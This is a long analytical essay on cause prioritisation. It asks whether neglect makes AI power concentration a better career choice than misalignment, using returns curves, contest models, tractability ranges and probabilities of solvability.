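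In general, let the work available at a quality of at least q be K ÷ q^α. K measures how much work there is, and α measures how quickly the supply grows as standards fall. People who start with the best work will have done this much by the time marginal value has fallen to q:

- R = K ÷ q^α

Solving for q gives marginal value as a function of the work done so far:

- q = (K ÷ R)^(1/α)

So η = 1/α. In the example, α is 2 and η is 0.5. Returns are logarithmic when α is 1, which means that halving the standard only doubles the available work. Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet of 100 problems is roughly such a case. A high α means that a field has a lot of work almost as good as the best. A funder who advertises money for research will probably face a high α, since mediocre proposals are usually plentiful.

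K reflects the size of a problem. In *Against neglectedness*, Cooper argues that returns diminish more slowly in larger problems because they contain more tasks of any given difficulty. For example, he says that building a robust system of global governance takes orders of magnitude more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. If misalignment contained ten times as much work as power concentration at every level of quality, the 1,000 people working on it would be no more crowded than 100 people working on power concentration. With logarithmic returns, the advantage of joining the smaller field would fall from a factor of 33 to 3.3. The table rules this out by assuming that the two problems are equally rewarding when the same number of people work on each, but anyone using the raw headcounts would need to check that assumption.

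The 0.375 in the table comes from global health, where Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used it to model the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective places to donate. Open Philanthropy expected roughly twice as much money to reach those charities as it had expected in 2019. With an η of 0.375, that doubling would reduce the good done by the last dollar by 23%.

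Open Philanthropy did not expect other areas to follow the same curve as GiveWell's top charities, which mostly run easily expanded programmes that buy and distribute commodities. Research and advocacy depend more on people, and its prior was that their returns are closer to logarithmic. It had no comparably good model of those areas, so this is an experienced funder's judgement rather than a measurement. Still, anyone who applies the 0.375 row to AI policy is using a number that Open Philanthropy considered too low for such work.

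Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain the difference with hypothetical figures. They measure cost-effectiveness against giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A bednet charity might score 1,100 on its first $10 million and 1,000 on the next $10 million, because it can move to an area with only slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might score 2,000 on its first $10 million and only 500 on the next, because there may not be enough suitable specialists to hire.

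That explanation applies to donors. A person choosing a career may be one of the missing specialists, so the returns to people and the returns to money can differ within one field. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, an 80,000 Hours staff member suggested calculating a field's "effective resources" by multiplying the square root of its funding by the square root of its talent. Quadrupling the funding then doubles what an extra person adds to effective resources. But if returns to effective resources are logarithmic, the extra funding also halves the value of each additional unit, so the extra person is worth the same as before. Under this formula, more funding makes a field that is short of people a better choice for a worker only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

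Isoelastic curves also fail when a field has close to zero workers. With any positive η, the formula gives the first worker an almost unlimited marginal value, but even the best opportunity in a real field has limited value. Lawyers and officials whom the headcount leaves out may also have already taken some of the best opportunities in power concentration. If they have done what the first 170 specialists would have done, the 31st specialist starts roughly where the 201st would have. Under logarithmic returns, the advantage over misalignment then falls from 33 to 5.

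### Square-root returns in young fields

The square-root row deserves attention because power concentration is a young field, and *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* found that a square root fits the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics better than a logarithm does.

If returns in both fields still followed a square root, the break-even ratio would be 5.8. But misalignment, with perhaps 1,000 people, may have grown past that stage. Suppose that returns follow a square root until a field has 300 people and are logarithmic after that, with no sudden jump in marginal value. An extra worker is then worth 3.2 times as much in a field of 30 people as in a field of 300, and 3.3 times as much in a field of 300 as in a field of 1,000, so the break-even ratio is about 10.5. If the change comes at 100 people instead, the ratio is about 18.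 The finding about young fields therefore reduces the advantage of joining the smaller field, but much of that advantage remains.

But this is weak evidence for a precise figure. The study also found that returns grow more slowly when the standard of quality is higher, so someone who thinks only a few outstanding results will matter should expect marginal value to fall faster than someone who values all competent work would. Mathematics and physics were already old subjects by the nineteenth century, so the early phases in the data may not resemble the work of the first few dozen people in a new field.

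Returns could plausibly diminish slowly at first, because early workers find work for later ones. Cooper points out that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which tasks are easy. Berger and Favaloro describe a similar case in global health, a $14 million grant to the charity Evidence Action to develop promising programmes that nobody was yet equipped to run. GiveWell expected it to open up roughly $40 million a year in new cost-effective opportunities by 2025. In the terms used above, the grant was meant to increase K. If early work on power concentration does the same, marginal value may fall only slowly as the field grows, or rise for a while.

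### Set-up costs, thresholds and increasing returns

Feng argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that most real returns curves are S-shaped, with progress starting slowly, then accelerating, and finally levelling off. He gives three reasons why returns might increase: some work needs a large investment before it does any good, people get better with practice, and some things become more useful as more people adopt them. He accepts that returns diminish when the benefits are separate and simply add up, as when a charity gives out bednets.

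Feng's main example is solar power. Global investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar generates only about 7% of the world's electricity. So he thinks solar power is entering its steepest phase and should not be counted as crowded.

Cotton-Barratt used similar falling production costs as evidence for logarithmic returns. Returns can be logarithmic by one measure and increasing by another. If the cost of a panel falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles, then doubling total spending buys about 2.8 times as many panels. Returns measured in panels are increasing, even if the breakthroughs that make panels cheaper arrive logarithmically. Returns to work on power concentration likewise depend on whether one counts new ideas for safeguards or institutions that have adopted them, since the tenth institution to copy a safeguard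 may find it much cheaper than the first did.

Returns would grow with the square of resources only in something like a network, where value depends on the number of pairs. Ten organisations that can all check one another's AI systems form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190. In such a field, one more person would add 33 times as much value by joining 1,000 people as by joining 30. Few fields can sustain such returns for long, and it is hard to see why work on power concentration would sustain them through its first thousand people.

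Increasing returns over a shorter range are easier to believe. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) surveyed German research groups in three scientific fields and found increasing returns at some group sizes and at least constant returns at the others, so at least some groups would have gained by growing. This finding applies to groups, not whole fields, and larger groups can be more productive even while their field runs out of easy problems. But a few dozen people spread over a handful of organisations may well be working in groups that are too small. If so, a newcomer might do better to join an existing team than to found another.

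The need for set-up work can raise or lower the value of joining a small field. Suppose the first 20 people in a field only build the organisations and contacts that the rest depend on, and returns are logarithmic in the number of people beyond those 20. Power concentration then has 10 people beyond the set-up stage and misalignment has 980, so the break-even ratio is 98. If the set-up takes 40 people instead, the 31st person working on power concentration achieves nothing yet, and the ratio falls to zero. The ratio therefore depends heavily on modest changes in a number that is very hard to estimate.

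Work on some problems produces almost no benefit until it is finished. Cooper calls these "clustered value problems" and gives eradicating a disease as an example. If a safeguard needs exactly 100 people and 30 are working on it, the 31st achieves nothing alone, but a foundation that pays for 70 more gets the entire benefit. A career adviser could therefore reasonably steer an individual away from a problem that a large foundation should fund.

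But the individual's contribution is worthless only if nobody else will join. Suppose the field will end up with between 50 and 150 people, with each number equally likely. One extra person then has about a 1% chance of taking the total from 99 to 100. A 1% chance of the whole benefit is worth a hundredth of it, which is also each person's average share. Within that range, returns are linear, so the value of an extra person doesn't depend on how many people already work on the problem. Cooper similarly concludes that every unit of work towards such a problem has equal value, including the dull work in the middle.

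The break-even ratio for a problem with a threshold therefore depends on how well the threshold is known and how likely the field is to reach it. If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required, Cotton-Barratt's argument applies and expected returns are logarithmic. If the threshold is roughly known and the field may or may not reach it, expected returns are closer to linear. If the field will certainly fall short, an extra person achieves nothing.

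### Contests with opponents

Economists model lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns and wars as contests, in which each side's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other side's. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, survey the formulas for converting effort into a chance of winning. The most common is the one that Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means competing for a privilege such as a government favour. If one side has resources r and the other has s, the formula is:

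- Chance of success for the first side = r^µ ÷ (r^µ + s^µ)

The exponent µ measures how strongly the outcome depends on effort. When µ is close to zero, the contest is a lottery, and when µ is very large, the side that puts in more effort almost always wins. When µ is 1, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, r ÷ (r + s), and the marginal value of its resources is s ÷ (r + s)².

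Suppose that 10,000 people, a number invented for this example, would work against limits on AI-enabled power. With µ at 1, a campaign of 30 people has a 0.30% chance of success, and one more person adds 0.0099 percentage points. A campaign of 1,000 has a 9.1% chance, and one more person adds 0.0083 points. An extra person adds only 1.2 times as much to the smaller campaign as to the larger one, compared with 33 times if returns are logarithmic. The difference is small because both campaigns are heavily outnumbered.

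The result depends heavily on µ. The following figures again assume 10,000 opponents.

| µ | Chance of success with 30 people | Chance with 1,000 people | Marginal value at 30 ÷ marginal value at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 24% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.30% | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.99% | 0.03 |

For a heavily outnumbered side, the chance of success is close to (r ÷ s)^µ, so returns roughly follow an isoelastic curve with η = 1 − µ. When µ is low, chance plays a larger part, so the first few people in a small campaign add more value.

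Hirshleifer pointed out that Tullock's formula belongs to one of two families. In Tullock's family, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so 10 people against 20 have the same chance as 10,000 against 20,000. In the other family, it depends on the difference, so a gap of 10,000 people is much worse than a gap of 10. In one common version, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(µ(s − r))), where r is the campaign's size, s is the number of opponents, and µ sets how much the difference matters. With 10,000 opponents and µ set at 0.001, adding a person to a campaign of 30 raises its chance of success only 0.38 times as much as adding one to a campaign of 1,000. Returns for the weaker side increase until the sides are equal, so if this family applies, it is better to add people to the larger campaign.

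The evidence on lobbying gives some indication of µ. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* tentatively concluded that groups which lobby more than their adversaries are slightly more likely to win. A side with twice the resources would win 67% of the time if µ were 1, and 59% if it were 0.5. "Slightly more likely" fits the lower figure better, which would restore part of the bonus for neglectedness. However, groups may spend most on the fights they expect to lose, which would make lobbying look less effective than it is. Jia and colleagues list this kind of feedback from expected outcomes to effort among the difficulties of estimating contest functions.

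A µ of 0.5 also gives 30 people a 5% chance against 10,000, which seems too high. Jia and colleagues describe versions of the formula that give one side's effort more weight than the other's. If a campaign's effort has no weight, being neglected doesn't help it. Unequal weights would explain why, as the same review concluded, opponents of a proposal get more for their money, and why universities without a representative on the right committee gained so little.

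The number of opponents may matter more than the number of allies. With µ at 1, someone who joins a campaign of 30 adds more than nine times as much to its chance of success if it has 1,000 opponents rather than 10,000, and about 60 times as much if it has only 100. This is a reason to start early that the usual case for neglectedness leaves out. A proposal to limit what governments or AI companies may do with AI might have few organised opponents until it looks likely to pass. But a growing campaign may also provoke its opponents to organise, and then some of the new supporters will only offset the opposition they created.

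An ordinary headcount can even add opposing sides together. Cooper notes that some climate campaigners promote nuclear power while others fight it. If their efforts cancelled out exactly, climate change would be no closer to being solved, but the money and people on both sides would make it look less neglected. In a contested field, a count of specialists means little unless we know what they are trying to achieve.

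### When other people also choose carefully

Diminishing returns within each problem do not by themselves make the neglected problem the better one to join. If everyone else were well informed, shared the same values and worked wherever they could do the most good, people would move from fields with low marginal value to fields with high marginal value until the two were equal. Differences in headcount would not indicate where one more person could do the most good. If 1,000 people had chosen misalignment in this way and 30 had chosen power concentration, then with logarithmic returns and equal importance, power concentration would have to be about 33 times less tractable. A field would be empty only if even the first person to join would achieve less there than elsewhere.

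A commenter on *Against neglectedness* raised a version of this objection. If people are rational enough to pick the best tasks within a field, the commenter argued, they should also be rational enough to pick the best field, so a large workforce is a sign that a field is worth joining. Someone replied that people think very differently about the two choices. A cancer researcher may choose carefully between projects without ever having compared cancer with malaria. They added that much of the value of effective altruism lies in noticing this discrepancy and trying to remove it.

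Another commenter defended diminishing returns without assuming that anybody chooses well. Even if people pick their tasks at random, more of the best tasks will be gone as more people join. If a field has 100 tasks and 30 people have each taken a different one at random, there is a 30% chance that the best is gone, rising to 90% with 90 people. The commenter conceded that this helps only a newcomer who can identify good tasks better than the people already there.

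These replies support a weaker version of the bonus. Funders and workers are partly informed and share some values, so some of the difference in headcount probably reflects real differences in what people can achieve in each field. The smaller field's expected advantage should therefore be lower than the returns curve alone implies. How much lower depends on why so few people chose it, and one cannot infer that from the headcount.

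Large fields can also leave good work undone. Cooper checked a list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that appeared to focus on factory farming, which he considers by far the most important near-term problem in that area. An effective newcomer might do very well even in such a crowded field. A commenter objected that in a busy field somebody else would probably have had the same idea. Cooper answered that this depends on how full the field is, not on how many people work in it. By his reasoning, a field with a third of its places filled has more room than a much smaller field that is half full.

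Returns must eventually diminish, whatever their shape at the start, because very good opportunities are limited. Open Philanthropy illustrates this with global health. About 5 million children under five die each year, and preventing all of those deaths would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year at the cost-effectiveness of the last dollar given to GiveWell's charities. If there were more than $3 billion a year of opportunities ten times as cost-effective, they would have to do as much good as ending child mortality altogether. But this calculation is little help in comparing 30 people with 1,000 working on AI power concentration, because both numbers are tiny compared with the total effort the problem could absorb.

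80,000 Hours never treated the raw formula as its final answer. One of its staff, replying to questions about *Against neglectedness*, thought that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order, and that 80,000 Hours' overall judgements already assumed a narrower gap than the simple formula implies. According to the same discussion, 80,000 Hours also considers personal fit (how well someone suits the work), which it thinks can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. A hundredfold difference is larger than all but one of the break-even ratios in the first table.

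### Which parts of the work resemble research and which resemble a contest

For research such as detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems, a break-even ratio between about 6 and 33 is reasonable, and the lower part of that range is more likely if young fields have square-root returns. Even this work is partly a contest, because whoever plants a hidden loyalty can study the published tests and try to defeat them. The bonus should shrink if the people hiding loyalties have more staff and money than the people trying to detect them.

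Working out which limits on the use of AI would prevent a power grab is also research, though it may have a set-up cost if a proposal needs legal and technical specialists before it is usable. Getting a legislature to enact those limits is a contest, with a break-even ratio between about 1 and 9 if µ is between 0.5 and 1 and there are many opponents. Persuading AI companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily is a contest with far fewer people to convince, but it may also have a threshold. If one company's refusal would leave most of the danger in place, agreement from the others achieves little until every company has agreed.

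Work on misalignment has the same mixture. Some people do technical research, while others lobby for regulation or try to persuade companies to be careful. So the comparison is cleanest between jobs of the same kind, such as two research jobs or two lobbying jobs.

When the curves differ, the starting assumption of equal marginal value at equal size is ambiguous, because it can hold at only one size. Suppose that misalignment research has logarithmic returns and 1,000 people, while lobbying on power concentration has 30 people and follows Tullock's formula with µ = 1 and 10,000 opponents. If the two would have equal marginal value with 30 people each, misalignment has lost most of its marginal value by growing to 1,000, and an additional person is worth 33 times as much on power concentration. If they would have equal marginal value with 1,000 people each, an additional person is worth only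 1.2 times as much on power concentration, because its marginal value is only slightly higher at 30 people than at 1,000. Anyone who calls the two problems "equally tractable" should therefore say at what size.

A newcomer can also choose between kinds of work within power concentration, so the return on the job they would do matters more than the average for the field. On the logarithmic curve, a sceptic who wants to justify turning down a research post in the field of 30 must show that it is more than 33 times less tractable than the equivalent post in the field of 1,000. For a lobbying post with µ at 1 and 10,000 opponents, showing that it is a quarter less tractable would be enough.

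## How much less tractable can one problem be than another?

If returns are logarithmic, the sceptic's case requires AI power concentration to be more than 33 times less tractable than misalignment. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argued that people suggest such gaps far too casually. In his example, Amy thinks cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but says that A might be 100 times less tractable, so B still deserves significant resources. Kwa accepts the 300-fold difference in scale. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at roughly 0.1%, while many alignment researchers put the risk from AI at around 30%. But Kwa doubts that A would be 100 times less tractable than B.

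### The hundredfold range

Kwa also measures tractability per doubling of resources, and takes 10% of the problem as his baseline. Because logarithmic returns keep that share constant, the range has two natural limits:

- A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline yields 1% per doubling. Solving 10% of it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present resources.
- A problem ten times more tractable yields 100% per doubling, so one doubling solves nearly all of it.

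Kwa thinks few problems fall outside these limits. He thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard conjecture in mathematics. And problems that could be solved by doubling the resources once are rarely both large and neglected. The 80,000 Hours scoring scale lets tractability vary by a factor of 10,000, but Kwa believes it really varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among problems that people bother to analyse.

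If misalignment is at the baseline of 10% per doubling, AI power concentration breaks even at 0.3%, well below Kwa's lower limit. Taken literally, a logarithmic curve with that slope implies that if all eight billion people alive worked on power concentration, they would solve about 8% of it, which few sceptics can mean. They could stay inside the range by putting power concentration at 1% and misalignment at 33%, but then three doublings, to 8,000 people, would solve misalignment. The rule is much less of an obstacle if the fields are closer in size. With 60 people working on power concentration and 300 on misalignment, the break-even ratio is 5, and a gap between 10% and 2% is unremarkable.

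The lower limit is also less certain for a small field. Increasing the workforce a thousandfold would give misalignment a million workers but power concentration only 30,000, less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. It isn't absurd to think that 30,000 people would solve only a tenth of a problem that involves armies, governments and the world's richest companies.

Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty leads to a similar conclusion. If the difficulty could span three factors of ten, each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. For a doubling to add only 1 point, the difficulty would have to span thirty factors of ten, and hardly anyone is that unsure how much work a problem needs. So uncertainty about difficulty cannot by itself make a problem extremely intractable. A sceptic needs a more definite belief, such as that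 the present effort is far below the minimum required, or that no solution exists.

### What a larger gap requires

According to Kwa, anyone who claims a larger gap is committed to at least one of these:

- The rival problem is unusually tractable.
- Returns depart strongly from a logarithmic curve.
- There is no feasible plan of attack on the supposedly intractable problem.

His example of a problem without logarithmic returns is clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a backyard. Each extra dollar pays for hauling away about the same amount, so returns are close to linear and it makes more sense to estimate the share of the problem solved per dollar. One commenter replied that returns eventually diminish even here, because only so many trucks fit in a backyard.

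A better case for the sceptic came from a commenter who described the logarithmic curve as a way to represent ignorance, to be dropped once we know how a problem is structured. When COVID emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Even so, going from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of success, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people. A sceptic who thinks power concentration resembles this case can believe that the next doubling would achieve almost nothing without believing that eight billion people would fail. But they need to say roughly where the threshold is and why the field will not reach it. The commenter also pointed out that early work can attract later money, which could restore something like logarithmic returns in expectation.

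Kwa takes examples of problems with no plan of attack from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who observed that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the potential rewards. Teleportation may be physically impossible. Even if it is possible, nobody knows where to begin, and someone who wanted to work on it could do little except study another part of physics and hope that it led to a new theory.

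Misalignment may fall under the same exception. A commenter noted that Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had said the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core of the AI problem. If that is right, someone who sets power concentration aside because there is no plan for solving it should also check whether there is one for misalignment.

### Illusions of tractability

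One commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. He answered that his assumption is about a single problem at different levels of funding, while his conclusion is about how different problems compare. This is fair, but the conclusion also rests on his guesses about Mars and the Riemann hypothesis, and these examples are much more sharply defined than most social problems.

People tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but small enough to make progress on. Another commenter observed that although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, it would sound odd to call global undernourishment more than 90% solved. Some of the similarity in tractability may therefore come from how people define problems. Changing the definition does no harm if the changes in importance and tractability offset each other. If a problem is redefined to be a tenth as large, solving 1%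 of it does a tenth as much good, but the same work solves ten times the share.

Errors arise when someone changes one factor and not the other. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, thinks Kwa's argument is sound but that people misapply it, which makes problems look more tractable than they are. Her example, which she calls a "cause-stuffing pump", starts with a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Someone then redefines the problem to include 100,000 more who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. If the hundredfold rule limits the fall in tractability to a factor of 100, the plan looks at least ten times better than before, although the money would go to the same 100 people.

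The rule fails here because there can be a hard limit on how much of a problem an approach can solve. Vaintrob doubts, for example, that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero. People alive today may have no predictable way to affect more than a tiny part of a problem as broad as how best to use resources in space. She proposes either narrowing the problem to the part that people can affect and reducing its importance to match, or estimating the value of a specific project directly.

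This matters for AI power concentration because the problem is broad. Suppose that existing approaches can affect only coups, that coups make up a fifth of the total danger, and that doubling effort would remove 10% of the danger from coups. The doubling would then remove 2% of the total danger. Multiplying the importance of coups by 10% gives the same answer as multiplying the importance of the whole problem by 2%, but multiplying the importance of the whole problem by 10% overstates the value of the work fivefold. Estimates for misalignment need the same correction if existing research addresses only some of the ways AI systems could go wrong.

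### Small fields, harmful effects and the long-run future

In a very small field, there may be no organisation to fund. A commenter on Kwa's post had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisation working on it. Money could eventually create such organisations, but the commenter doubted that returns would be logarithmic in the meantime. Power concentration already has a handful of organisations working on it, so it avoids the worst of this problem. The commenter also made a separate claim, that neglect is itself a sign of intractability.

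Another objection is that some work might do harm, whereas Kwa's range depends on each doubling of effort solving some positive share of a problem. A commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the interventions he examines are as likely to be net negative as net positive. Suppose a doubling of effort has a 55% chance of solving 1% of a problem and a 45% chance of making it 1% worse. The expected gain is 0.1%, a tenth of Kwa's lower limit, even though the work changes the problem by 1% either way. Harm is a serious possibility in work on power concentration, because a safeguard that gives a government more control over AI companies could make a coup by that government easier. More effort would help only if some of it went into finding out which safeguards do good.

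In a separate Effective Altruism Forum discussion of economic growth, one participant accepted the hundredfold range for the global health programmes that effective altruists seriously consider, but suspected that it held because any programme with enough evidence behind it is already solving more than 0.5% of its problem. Attempts to influence the very long-term course of human culture have no such filter. The participant guessed that their tractability might vary by a factor of at least a million, and that many would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving 10% of the problem. *But is increasing the value of futures tractable* similarly argues that improving the long-run future is significantly less tractable than reducing existential risk, because long-term trajectories are complex, evidence is lacking and robust interventions are hard to identify.

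The figure of six factors of ten is a guess about interventions, whereas Kwa's range is about whole problems. A problem can contain thousands of hopeless projects and still be tractable if people can recognise the good ones. Without feedback they may not be able to, and then the hopeless projects reduce what an average doubling achieves. Power concentration falls somewhere in between. Its worst effects could last for centuries, but much of the work aims to prevent a seizure of power at a particular time, by people whose methods are at least partly foreseeable. That makes it more like reducing an existential risk than steering a culture. Feedback is still poor, because nobody can count the coups that a safeguard deterred.

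### Problems that may be impossible

Kwa's lower limit applies only to problems that are solvable in theory. A commenter on the Global Priorities Project derivation of logarithmic returns asked how long one should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes success is possible. If the probability that this assumption is true is p, working on the problem is worth p times what it would be if success were known to be possible.

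Each break-even ratio can be converted into a break-even probability. Suppose that misalignment is certainly solvable, and that power concentration has probability p of being solvable and, if it is, would be equally rewarding to work on at equal size. Power concentration is then the worse problem to work on only if p is below 1 divided by the break-even ratio.

| Returns curve | η | 30 people against 1,000 | 60 against 300 | 24 against 3,000 |
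|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 3% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 17% | 45% | 9% |
| Slower than square root | 0.375 | 27% | 55% | 16% |

If 30 people work on power concentration and 1,000 on misalignment, and returns are logarithmic, a sceptic must be at least 97% confident that nothing can be done about power concentration. That means p, the chance that something can be done, must be no higher than 3%. With an η of 0.375, 73% confidence is enough, which puts the threshold for p at 27%. For lobbying against 10,000 opponents, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the lobbyists, the threshold is 83%, so a one-in-five chance that the campaign is hopeless would favour working on misalignment. All these thresholds for p halve if misalignment has only a 50% chance of being solvable.

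One can easily count p twice. An estimate that a doubling would solve 2% of a problem in expectation should already allow for the chance that it would solve nothing, so multiplying the estimate by p discounts for that chance again.

The value of p also depends on what "solvable" means. Unlike a fusion reactor, which either works or doesn't, a safeguard can make a power grab less likely without ruling it out. For power concentration, p is best read as the probability that more work could appreciably reduce the risk, which should be higher than the probability that it could eliminate the risk.

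Failed attempts should lower p, though perhaps by less than one might expect. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined an engineer who gives a difficult bridge design a 25% chance of being possible, and who would lower that to less than 10% after working for some time without success. In Cotton-Barratt's model, falling from 25% to 10% requires failure across two-thirds of the plausible range of difficulty on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that power concentration has a 50% chance of being solvable, and that a solution would take between 10 and 100,000 person-years if one exists. If thirty people work for a year without success, p falls only to 47%, so their failure is very weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. After 1,000 person-years without success, p falls to 33%.

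Early work can also help by showing whether the problem is solvable. If thirty people establish that nothing can be done, they can move to something else, and a funder considering a larger programme can save the money. If they find something that works, others have a reason to join. Multiplying by p captures the direct chance of success but leaves out this benefit.

### Outcomes that may already be settled

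A problem can also be a poor choice because it will turn out well without any help. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) considers this possibility together with that of certain failure, and begins with the example of a campaign to pass a bill in a city council. If the councillors are undecided and likely to use their own judgement, the bill may have even odds, and lobbying a few of them could make the difference. If instead the mayor has already taken a firm position that most councillors will follow, and the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on, the odds are still even but lobbying will probably change nothing.

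Forethought's model works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It assumes that a unit of effort always adds the same amount, a, to the logarithm of the odds. If q is the chance of success by default, then:

- Gain in the chance of success from one unit of effort = a × q(1 − q)

The gain is largest when q is 50% and shrinks towards zero at either extreme. Effort that raises a 50% chance to 60% would raise a 1% chance only to about 1.5%. When q is itself uncertain, one has to average q(1 − q) over its possible values. The average of q(1 − q) is the average of q minus the average of q², and the average of q² equals the square of the mean plus the variance. So, if m is the mean of q:

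- Expected gain = a × (m(1 − m) − variance of q)

Two people can therefore agree on the overall odds of success but disagree greatly about the value of extra work. Each belief in the table below gives a 50% chance of success overall. Forethought starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent ignorance of a probability, which puts extra weight near 0% and 100%.

| Belief about q | Expected q(1 − q) | Gain compared with a known 50% |
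|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 0.167 | 67% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.125 | 50% |
| Either 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 19% |
| Either 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* discusses a related mistake, which is to ignore the spread of one's beliefs about tractability. Only the mean estimate matters in the three-factor formula, but the post calls using it alone "technically correct but quite misleading" for problems that people either solve completely or not at all. Suppose a field will do about 1,000 person-years of work before a deadline. If the problem needs close to 1,000, a little extra work could determine whether it is solved in time. If it is equally likely to need 10 or 1,990, the average is still 1,000, but a little extra work makes no difference in either case.

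Forethought built its model to assess work on "flourishing", which means reaching a mostly great future, given that civilisation survives. On its best guess about the default chance of flourishing, uncertainty reduces the expected gain from this work by about 60% compared with knowing that chance exactly. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, so survival looks about twice as good relative to flourishing as it did before accounting for uncertainty. These numbers come from subjective probabilities, and Forethought treats a factor of two as a small change when everything is so uncertain.

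For AI power concentration, q is the chance that power remains dispersed if nobody adds to present efforts. It could be very high, perhaps because several companies and countries keep pace with one another and courts and elections continue to work, or very low, perhaps because AI labour gives whoever controls the most of it an advantage that laws cannot contain. Someone who thinks that q is either 1% or 99% should value extra work 25 times less than someone who is sure that it is 50%. If a unit of effort moves the log-odds 33 times as far in the smaller field, as logarithmic returns suggest, that 25-fold difference would reduce power concentration's advantage over misalignment from 33 to 1.3, provided that misalignment is known to have even odds.

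But the default odds of avoiding misalignment are no better known. AI takeover might be as easy to avert as the millennium bug, or it might be nearly inevitable once anyone builds superintelligent AI, and Forethought allows for both when it discusses survival. If the default chance of avoiding misalignment is either 5% or 95%, power concentration keeps an advantage of about 7. If beliefs about the two problems are equally polarised, the reductions cancel and the advantage returns to 33. So the possibility that power concentration is already settled one way or the other weakens the case for working on it only to the extent that misalignment is less likely to be settled.

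Forethought acknowledges a large gap in the model, which is that a varies enormously between problems, and even between units of effort on the same problem. The formula also assumes that a doesn't depend on q. If power concentration is hard to stop because governments and companies can ignore outside pressure, then both q and a are low, and extra work is worth even less than the formula implies. Forethought does not offer the model as a general replacement for the three-factor framework, and recommends focusing mainly on how promising specific interventions are.

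The value of p to use with this model depends on how importance is measured. Suppose there is a 40% chance that something prevents extreme power concentration anyway, a 40% chance that it happens whatever anyone does, and a 20% chance that it happens unless more people work to prevent it. If an analyst measures importance by the expected harm if nobody does more, p should be 33%, because there is a 60% chance of harm and a third of that is preventable. This is above all three thresholds for 30 people against 1,000. Setting p at 20%, which is below the 27% threshold in the earlier table, would count the chance that the danger never arrives twice.

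Evidence could narrow these beliefs. Forethought regards nuclear near misses as solid evidence that human survival was never guaranteed. Coups that narrowly failed are similar evidence that the outcome of an attempt to seize power need not be settled in advance. But many of them failed because soldiers or officials refused to cooperate, so they are weaker evidence about coups carried out with AI.

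## Is neglect evidence that a problem cannot be solved?

A sceptic who says that little can be done about AI power concentration may have direct evidence, such as the strength of the economic forces involved. But the small headcount can also serve as the evidence. The argument is then:

1. Competent people have looked at the problem.
2. They would have worked on it if they had seen a lever, which is a concrete action that someone could take and that would plausibly change the outcome.
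3. They did not work on it.
4. So there is probably no lever.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that people who look at a problem will see a way to make progress if one exists. Some ways may be visible only to someone who has studied the problem for a year, and few people will do that if their first look is discouraging.

### The comparison with an efficient market

80,000 Hours accepts a cautious version of this argument. Some effective altruists make the same point in reverse, saying that if many people are working on a problem, that is noisy evidence that the problem is tractable or important. Others apply the argument to international cooperation, forecasting and institutional decision-making. A political scientist or an economist who made real progress on these would win recognition, so if few people try, progress is probably hard.

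GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) compares doing good to trading in an efficient financial market, where traders spot underpriced shares so quickly that an outsider can rarely profit from them. GiveWell suggests that people also get rewards for doing good, including recognition and pride in their work, so somebody has probably already taken the easiest opportunities. Foundation staff often told GiveWell that they looked for areas others had neglected.

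GiveWell at first expected to find many excellent projects without funding, but experience made it less confident. In 2012 it became interested in research on how to improve research itself, and could not identify any major foundation working on it. When it looked more closely, it found several major funders, most of them about as new to the area as GiveWell was. It concluded that finding a promising area that everyone ignores is nearly impossible, although many areas may be underfunded.

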